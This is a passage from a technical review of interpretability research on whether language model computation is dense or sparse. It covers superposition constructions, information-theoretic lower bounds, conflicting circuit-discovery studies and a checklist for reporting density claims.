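If there were 4,950 neurons, each could compute one AND as ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 1), with zero weight on the other 98 inputs. In the trained networks, every neuron instead depended on every input and contributed to every output. Nearly every weight in W took one of two values, typically around 0.1 for three quarters of the weights and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern.

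To see how this works, pick two inputs and sort the neurons by their weights on them. About 56% of neurons have the positive weight on both (class A), 19% have it only on the first (B1), 19% only on the second (B2), and 6% on neither (C). With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their activations are:

| Class | Both inputs on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
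| A | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| B1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Four times (A + C − B1 − B2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the AND of the two inputs. For a different pair of inputs, the same neurons fall into different classes, so the network can reuse all of them. Other active inputs add noise, but the output layer reduces it by averaging over the many neurons in each class.

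Newgas compares this solution with a sparse construction from earlier theoretical work, in which each weight is 1 with probability (log m)²/√d and otherwise 0. An approximate calculation gives these error variances, ignoring constant factors:

| Construction | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Sparse | s / (√d (log m)²) |
| Learned, dense | s² / d |

When s is small, the dense solution is more accurate because it averages over more neurons. Newgas acknowledges that the calculation isn't a rigorous proof.

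The sparse construction is not very sparse at the sizes used in the experiments. With m = 100 and d = 1,000, about 67% of its weights are nonzero, according to its formula with natural logarithms. Reducing this to 1% would take about 4.5 million neurons. A better sparse solution to compare against is one neuron per AND, which is exact and connects each neuron to only 2 of the 100 inputs. Newgas reports that the networks didn't learn this solution even when they had the 4,950 neurons it needs.

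Weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, may be part of the reason. The penalty is the same for one weight of 1 as for 100 weights of 0.1, although the 100 weights add up to 10. It therefore favours solutions that spread a computation over many small weights.

This is good evidence that a trained network can be dense when a sparse solution is available, but it doesn't establish the size of the smallest circuit. Newgas examined the weights but did not ablate neurons or search for circuits. By the formula above, keeping a random half of the neurons and rescaling the output weights should only double the error variance, so a much smaller circuit could compute a single AND if the error tolerance is loose.

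In a further test, Newgas fixed the first layer at random values and trained only the rest. The output weights showed a similar pattern, and the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. A person can therefore understand the dense network from one table and a rule for sorting neurons, even though a circuit diagram would include every connection.

### Lower bounds for computing in superposition

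Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove lower bounds for networks that compute many such ANDs at once. They use a counting argument like Shannon's. If an architecture can compute any function in a large family just by changing its parameters, the parameters must contain enough bits to tell the functions apart.

For example, suppose the network has 100 inputs and must compute 1,000 different ANDs of input pairs in a given order. There are 4,950 pairs, so there are 4,950 × 4,949 × ... × 3,951 possible lists of ANDs, and specifying one takes about 12,100 bits. For almost every list, the parameters need at least that many bits, regardless of the architecture. In general, computing m′ outputs requires on the order of m′ log m′ bits of parameters, even if the network may be wrong on some inputs.

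This is a bound on information rather than on the number of connections, and a very sparse network almost meets it. If each of 1,000 neurons reads one pair of inputs, a list of the pairs describes the whole network. Naming each pair takes about 12.3 bits, so the list takes about 12,300 bits.

Adler and Shavit also show that if we further assume square weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per parameter, a network needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. They construct a network that uses about √m′ log m′, which is close to this minimum. Its matrices have on the order of m′(log m′)² parameters, while the task needs m′ log m′ bits. The weights of a network this small must therefore hold as much information as they can, up to a logarithmic factor.

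This may be the closest thing to a proof that superposition makes a network dense, but it applies only to the network's own neurons. In a basis with one unit for each AND, each unit has two incoming connections, so the same computation is sparse.

The bound also doesn't cover the network that Newgas trained. It holds for almost every function in a family, but the universal-AND task is one fixed function. A short program can list all 4,950 pairs in order, so the task contains very little information.

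*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a layer needs so that single threshold units can read every pairwise AND from it. The paper assumes that each feature has a random direction and that k of the m features are active. When m is much larger than k, the minimum is between about 2k log m and 16k log m, depending on how one counts errors and whether one optimises the units' thresholds. The minimum is precise because the paper fixes the kind of representation and the kind of unit in advance. It is a lower bound on the layer's width, not on the number of connections.

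### Three claims that sound alike

"No sparse circuit exists" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would establish it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The function has no sparse implementation | A lower bound for every permitted way of computing the function | Any small program or network that computes it within the tolerance |
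| This network doesn't use a sparse implementation | A lower bound for every admissible decomposition of this network | A small faithful circuit that passes the controls |
| Present methods can't find a sparse implementation in this network | Failed searches by a range of current methods | One successful search |

If a function has no sparse implementation, no network can use one and no sound method can find one. But a sparse implementation may exist even if a network doesn't use it, as when a single matrix computes the Fourier transform. A network could also use a sparse implementation that every current method misses.

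Most tasks in the circuit literature clearly have sparse implementations. A few lines of code can choose the name that appears only once, or pick "is" or "are" for sentences built from a template. If a network is dense on these tasks, the density comes from the network rather than the task. It is more plausible that a model's whole next-word distribution has no sparse implementation, because it reflects a huge number of facts. A counting argument could show that most collections of facts of that size need many bits. But no known technique gives a useful lower bound for one particular model, and a bound on bits would still allow many of the weights to be zero.

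To show that a particular network doesn't use a sparse implementation, a researcher can examine the weights, as Newgas did, or prove a bound for one decomposition at a time. The bound is easy to prove when the units' contributions to the logit difference add up, as they do for the neurons of the last MLP when the rest of the network and the final normalisation stay fixed. No circuit of k units can then contribute more than the sum of the k largest contributions. Suppose the contributions of 1,000 neurons add up to 4.0 and the 100 largest add up to 2.5. A circuit of 100 neurons can't supply 90% of the total, which is 3.6, and proving this doesn't require a search over circuits.

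The proof fails if the basis can change. A single direction in the MLP's output carries the whole 4.0, so the layer needs only one unit in a basis that includes that direction. In earlier layers, contributions pass through further nonlinear steps, so their effects on the output no longer simply sum, and finding the smallest circuit is computationally hard in general. For a very small network, a researcher could still test every subset of the units in each basis on a fixed list, but this could prove density only for those bases.

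Failed searches directly show only that present methods haven't found a sparse decomposition. They become evidence about the network if the same methods reliably find planted circuits of similar size and complexity, including after a change of basis. Even then, the evidence covers only the kinds of structure that were planted. Testing a method on planted low-rank and sparse matrices, for example, wouldn't show whether it could find the ten stages of a fast Fourier transform.

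## Assessing two studies that reached opposite conclusions

Kervadec and colleagues concluded that language models generally compute densely, while Arora and colleagues concluded that language models' circuits are sparse in the neuron basis. The table compares the two studies' settings.

| Setting | Kervadec and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13 Qwen, OLMo 2 and Mistral models | Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models |
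| Units | Edges: one head's contribution from one token to another, one whole MLP at one token, or one residual connection | Single MLP neurons |
| Counted per token position | Yes | Yes |
| Parts that always stay on | None | Attention heads and residual connections |
| Ablation | Zero | Mean, with zero in one replication |
| Faithfulness measure | Total variation over the whole vocabulary | Normalised logit difference between two verb forms |
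| Inputs | 5,000 Wikipedia fragments, with separate circuits for each | Four sets of agreement sentences, with one series of circuits for each set |
| Ranking method | Size of the vector that an edge carries | Integrated Gradients or RelP |
| Quantity reported | Area under the curve of error against share of edges | Number of neurons that gives high faithfulness and low completeness scores |

The only setting the studies share is that both count units separately at each token position. They don't have a single model in common.

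### Why the results don't contradict each other

The agreement prompt "The secretaries near the cars" has six tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, including a start marker. If each token attends to itself and the tokens before it, the graph that Kervadec and colleagues use has 690 edges per layer, of which 672 are attention edges, 12 are residual edges and 6 are MLP edges. Arora and colleagues ablated only MLP neurons, so all the attention and residual edges stayed on. Their circuit of about 200 neurons contains 0.007% of the model's neurons at these positions, but the same experiment keeps more than 99% of the graph's edges.

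The agreement circuit is therefore compatible with the dense result, which rests on an edge count that can't detect sparsity among neurons. Kervadec and colleagues' general conclusion still goes beyond their evidence, because they tested only one graph with one search method.

The studies agree more closely on the effect of removing the selected parts. In their follow-up, Kervadec and colleagues zeroed only the attention and MLP edges in each subgraph and left the rest of the model running. The error stayed low for subgraphs with less than 0.01% of the edges, then quickly became very high for larger ones. Arora and colleagues also found that removing a small circuit destroyed most of the behaviour. Both results suggest that predictions depend heavily on a small part of the model, although zero ablation may exaggerate the damage. A small part can be necessary without being sufficient, and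 Kervadec and colleagues recommend distinguishing the two.

### Changing one setting at a time

The search method is worth checking first, because the follow-up found far smaller subgraphs after changing how it selected edges. Arora and colleagues also compare search methods for Llama 3.1 on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. Averaged over five tasks, the error was 0.59 for information flow routes, the method that Kervadec and colleagues adapted, compared with 0.08 for RelP and 0.74 for random circuits. Kervadec and colleagues had replaced that method's scoring rule, so 0.59 doesn't measure their own search, but it is still a reason to repeat their experiment with RelP.

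Each row below changes one other setting and leaves the rest of the study as it was.

| Change | If the circuit size changes greatly | If it hardly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Kervadec: use neurons as units and leave attention on | Few neurons are enough for general text, and the edge count hid this | Many neurons are needed too, or the search misses the smaller circuit |
| Kervadec: replace edges with their means instead of zeros | Many edges supply constants, or zeros disrupt the model | The choice between zeros and means isn't the cause |
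| Kervadec: measure the logit difference between the model's two most likely words | Most of the edges serve the rest of the distribution | Even a choice between two words takes many edges |
| Arora: measure total variation | A few neurons choose the verb form, but many shape the other probabilities | The sparsity extends to the whole prediction on these sentences |
| Arora: use Wikipedia text and the two most likely words | Agreement is unusually sparse | The sparsity extends beyond agreement |
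| Arora: ablate attention heads as well | The heads that stayed on did much of the work | A small circuit is enough even when attention counts |

Kervadec and colleagues themselves suggest mean ablation. An attention edge connects two particular positions, so a researcher would have to average the edge over other fragments at the same two positions, or state another rule.

Changing one setting at a time can miss a cause that involves two settings. Suppose a circuit needs 80% of the units when measured with zero ablation and total variation. Switching only to mean ablation lowers this to 76%, because many units are still needed to shape the probabilities of other words. Switching only to the logit difference lowers it to 78%, because many units are still needed to supply constants. Making both changes could lower it to 2%. A researcher who tried each change separately would wrongly conclude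 that neither matters much.

### A grid of 54 comparisons

To catch such combinations, a researcher can take one model and one set of inputs and search for the smallest circuit under every combination of these settings:

- **Basis:** MLP outputs, MLP neurons or transcoder features
- **Granularity:** each position separately or all positions together
- **Ablation:** zero, mean or optimal
- **Measure:** logit difference, most likely word or total variation

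This gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 cells. The researcher should fix a tolerance for each measure beforehand and keep the same attention heads running throughout. Sizes for different measures aren't directly comparable, because an error of 0.05 in total variation has no exact equivalent in logit difference.

A density claim can be tested with nine of the 54 cells, the ones that combine optimal ablation with separate positions for each basis and measure. For the same measure, optimal ablation never requires a larger circuit than zero or mean ablation. A circuit that uses the same units at every position is still valid when positions are counted separately, and its share of the units is the same. No other cell with the same basis and measure can therefore have a smaller true minimum. If the true minimum is large in all nine cells, it is large in all 54. If a search finds a smaller share in one of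 the other cells, the search in the matching cell of the nine missed a circuit.

The time saved matters for large models. If each cell took 35 hours, as Bhaskar and colleagues' search did in a 13-billion-parameter model, the full grid would take 79 days and the nine cells would take 13.

The next table gives invented results for three networks. Each entry is the range of circuit sizes, as a share of the units, over the six combinations of granularity and ablation, so each column covers all 54 cells.

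| Basis | Measure | Large everywhere | Small in one basis | Depends on the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | Logit difference | 61–93% | 52–88% | 0.9–4% |
| MLP outputs | Most likely word | 68–95% | 60–91% | 2–7% |
| MLP outputs | Total variation | 84–99% | 79–97% | 71–96% |
| MLP neurons | Logit difference | 47–86% | 44–83% | 0.8–3% |
| MLP neurons | Most likely word | 55–90% | 51–87% | 2–6% |
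| MLP neurons | Total variation | 78–98% | 74–96% | 68–95% |
| Transcoder features | Logit difference | 42–81% | 0.2–1% | 0.7–3% |
| Transcoder features | Most likely word | 50–85% | 0.4–2% | 2–6% |
| Transcoder features | Total variation | 75–97% | 2–6% | 66–94% |

The network whose circuits are large in every analysis gives the best support for the claim that computation is dense. Even its smallest circuit contains 42% of the units, so the choice of ablation or measure can't explain the result. The claim still covers only the three bases tested, and it is weak if the same search fails to find circuits planted as a check.

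If the transcoder circuit in the second network stays faithful without the error terms and passes the other controls, the transcoder results show that the network's computation is not dense in general. The large neuron circuits then show only that the computation is dense in the neuron basis.

The third network needs few units to choose between two words but most of its units to match the whole distribution, whichever basis the analyst uses. If a real model had this pattern, conclusions like those of the two studies could both be true, because they would describe different behaviours.

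Nobody appears to have published such a grid for a language model. The existing results suggest a mixture of the second and third patterns. Arora and colleagues found that circuit size depended heavily on the basis, and Kervadec and colleagues found in a follow-up that it depended heavily on how much of the distribution the circuit had to match.

### The same models, extracted in different ways

Sheng and Fu (2026) ran a smaller comparison of this kind in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, using models trained to write proofs in Lean. Lean is a language that lets a computer check proofs. The model's input is some available facts and a goal, and its output is the next command, called a tactic.

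Four of the nine synthetic tasks require a single rule, such as combining proofs of p and q into a proof of "p and q". The other five combine rules, as in proving "(p and q) or r" without a proof of r. Names are random and some facts are irrelevant, but the rules never change, so differences between circuits are less likely to come from uncontrolled changes in the task.

The main models have eight layers and about 416 million parameters. Some are dense, and others have between 25% and 90% of their weights fixed at zero. From each model, Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of graph:

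- The core circuit contains attention output channels and MLP neurons that together preserve the correct tactic.
- The extended support graph adds the parts that read from the residual stream, direct attention and write back to the stream.
- The fixed-loss pruning graph is the smallest tested set of top-ranked parts whose loss stays within a set budget.

For the tasks that combine rules, the core circuit contained 51–78% of its possible nodes on average, depending on how the model was trained. The pruning graph contained about 25% at the main loss budget. The two graphs have different sets of possible nodes, so these percentages aren't directly comparable. The core circuit may also be much larger than necessary, because Sheng and Fu select the version with the highest accuracy and consider size only to break ties.

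Loosening the loss budget from 0.04 to 0.20 lowered the pruning graph's average share from 36% to 24%. But at 0.04, only 30% of the selected circuits met the budget. When none of the tested circuits met it, the procedure used the one with the lowest loss, so the 36% average includes many circuits that exceeded the budget.

### Overlap that came from breaking ties

Sheng and Fu also tested whether a dense model and a 75% sparse model use the same attention heads. They counted the selected connections through each head and compared the top ten heads in each model. The overlap (intersection over union) was 0.67 on prompts that both models solved and 0.55 on near misses.

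But many heads had the same count, and the software broke ties by choosing the lowest-numbered head. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to about 0.03 for both sets of prompts, even though the graphs and scores were the same. For example, if 100 heads tie for first place in both models, choosing the first ten gives identical lists, while choosing ten at random for each model gives lists that share one head on average.

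Even without ties, a high overlap can be uninformative if random choices overlap almost as much. When Sheng and Fu extracted graphs twice from the same sparse model, the top ten groups of connections overlapped by about 0.8, but random choices from the available groups overlapped by 0.75–0.77. The top ten groups in the dense and sparse models overlapped by 0.16 on solved prompts, almost the same as the random baseline of 0.155.

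Low overlap between heads doesn't show that the models use different mechanisms either. Reordering the heads within a layer leaves a transformer's output unchanged, so two models could do the same thing with differently numbered heads. Sheng and Fu give an example where both models follow the same broad route through different components.

### Orderings that persist and orderings that don't

Ranking models by circuit size may be safer than comparing exact sizes. Sheng and Fu tested this on three groups of models that had different supervised training, followed by the same reinforcement learning. During supervised training, one group learned all the tasks in stages, another learned only the single-rule tasks, and the third learned only the combined tasks.

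The three groups kept the same order by circuit size when Sheng and Fu extracted the core circuit again. The order also held in the other two graphs when they represented a head's query and key as one node or as two.

The order was less stable under larger changes. In the pruning graph, the models trained in stages had the largest circuits at a budget of 0.04, but the models trained on single rules had the largest at 0.08 and above. At the main budget, the pruning graph was smallest for the models trained on combined tasks, while the core circuit was smallest for those trained in stages. So even a claim that one model is denser than another must specify the graph and tolerance. The models trained on single rules also solved only about 4–6% of the combined tasks, so the circuits found in them for those tasks mostly describe a behaviour the models don't have.

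Another control tests whether a circuit is specific to its task. Sheng and Fu kept only the circuits for the single rules that make up a combined task, and these preserved 86–96% of the model's predictions. Circuits for the wrong rules still preserved 68–89%, while random circuits of the same size preserved 9–33%, so much of what a circuit preserves may come from the format the tasks share. The results may not extend to other formats, because models that scored 96% on the usual prompts scored below 3% when the format changed.

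### A checklist for density claims

Sheng and Fu recommend that circuit studies state which graph they report, the extraction rule and threshold, how they score units and break ties, and the random baseline. They also ask for the treatment of queries and keys, the level at which the study compares circuits, and any control checks. A density claim needs some further details, so a researcher making one should state:

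- **Claim:** the behaviour, the inputs, and whether "dense" applies to one decomposition or to every admissible one
- **Graph:** the basis, the units, the treatment of positions, queries and keys, and any parts that always stay on
- **Ablation:** the replacement values used in the search and in the final test, and the data behind any averages
- **Measure:** the tolerance fixed beforehand, and the full curve of error against circuit size
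- **Search:** the ranking method, the number of runs, the tie-breaking rule, and what happens when no circuit meets the tolerance
- **Size:** the number of units, their share of the total, and the number of connections
- **Learned units:** the size of the dictionary and the faithfulness without error terms
- **Controls:** the results for random circuits, circuits from other tasks, networks with random weights, and planted circuits
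- **Redundancy:** whether another circuit can do the task after the first is removed
- **Other settings:** every combination tried, including those that gave a small circuit

Neither Kervadec and colleagues nor Arora and colleagues report testing their search on a planted circuit. This omission weakens the case for dense computation more than the case for sparse computation.
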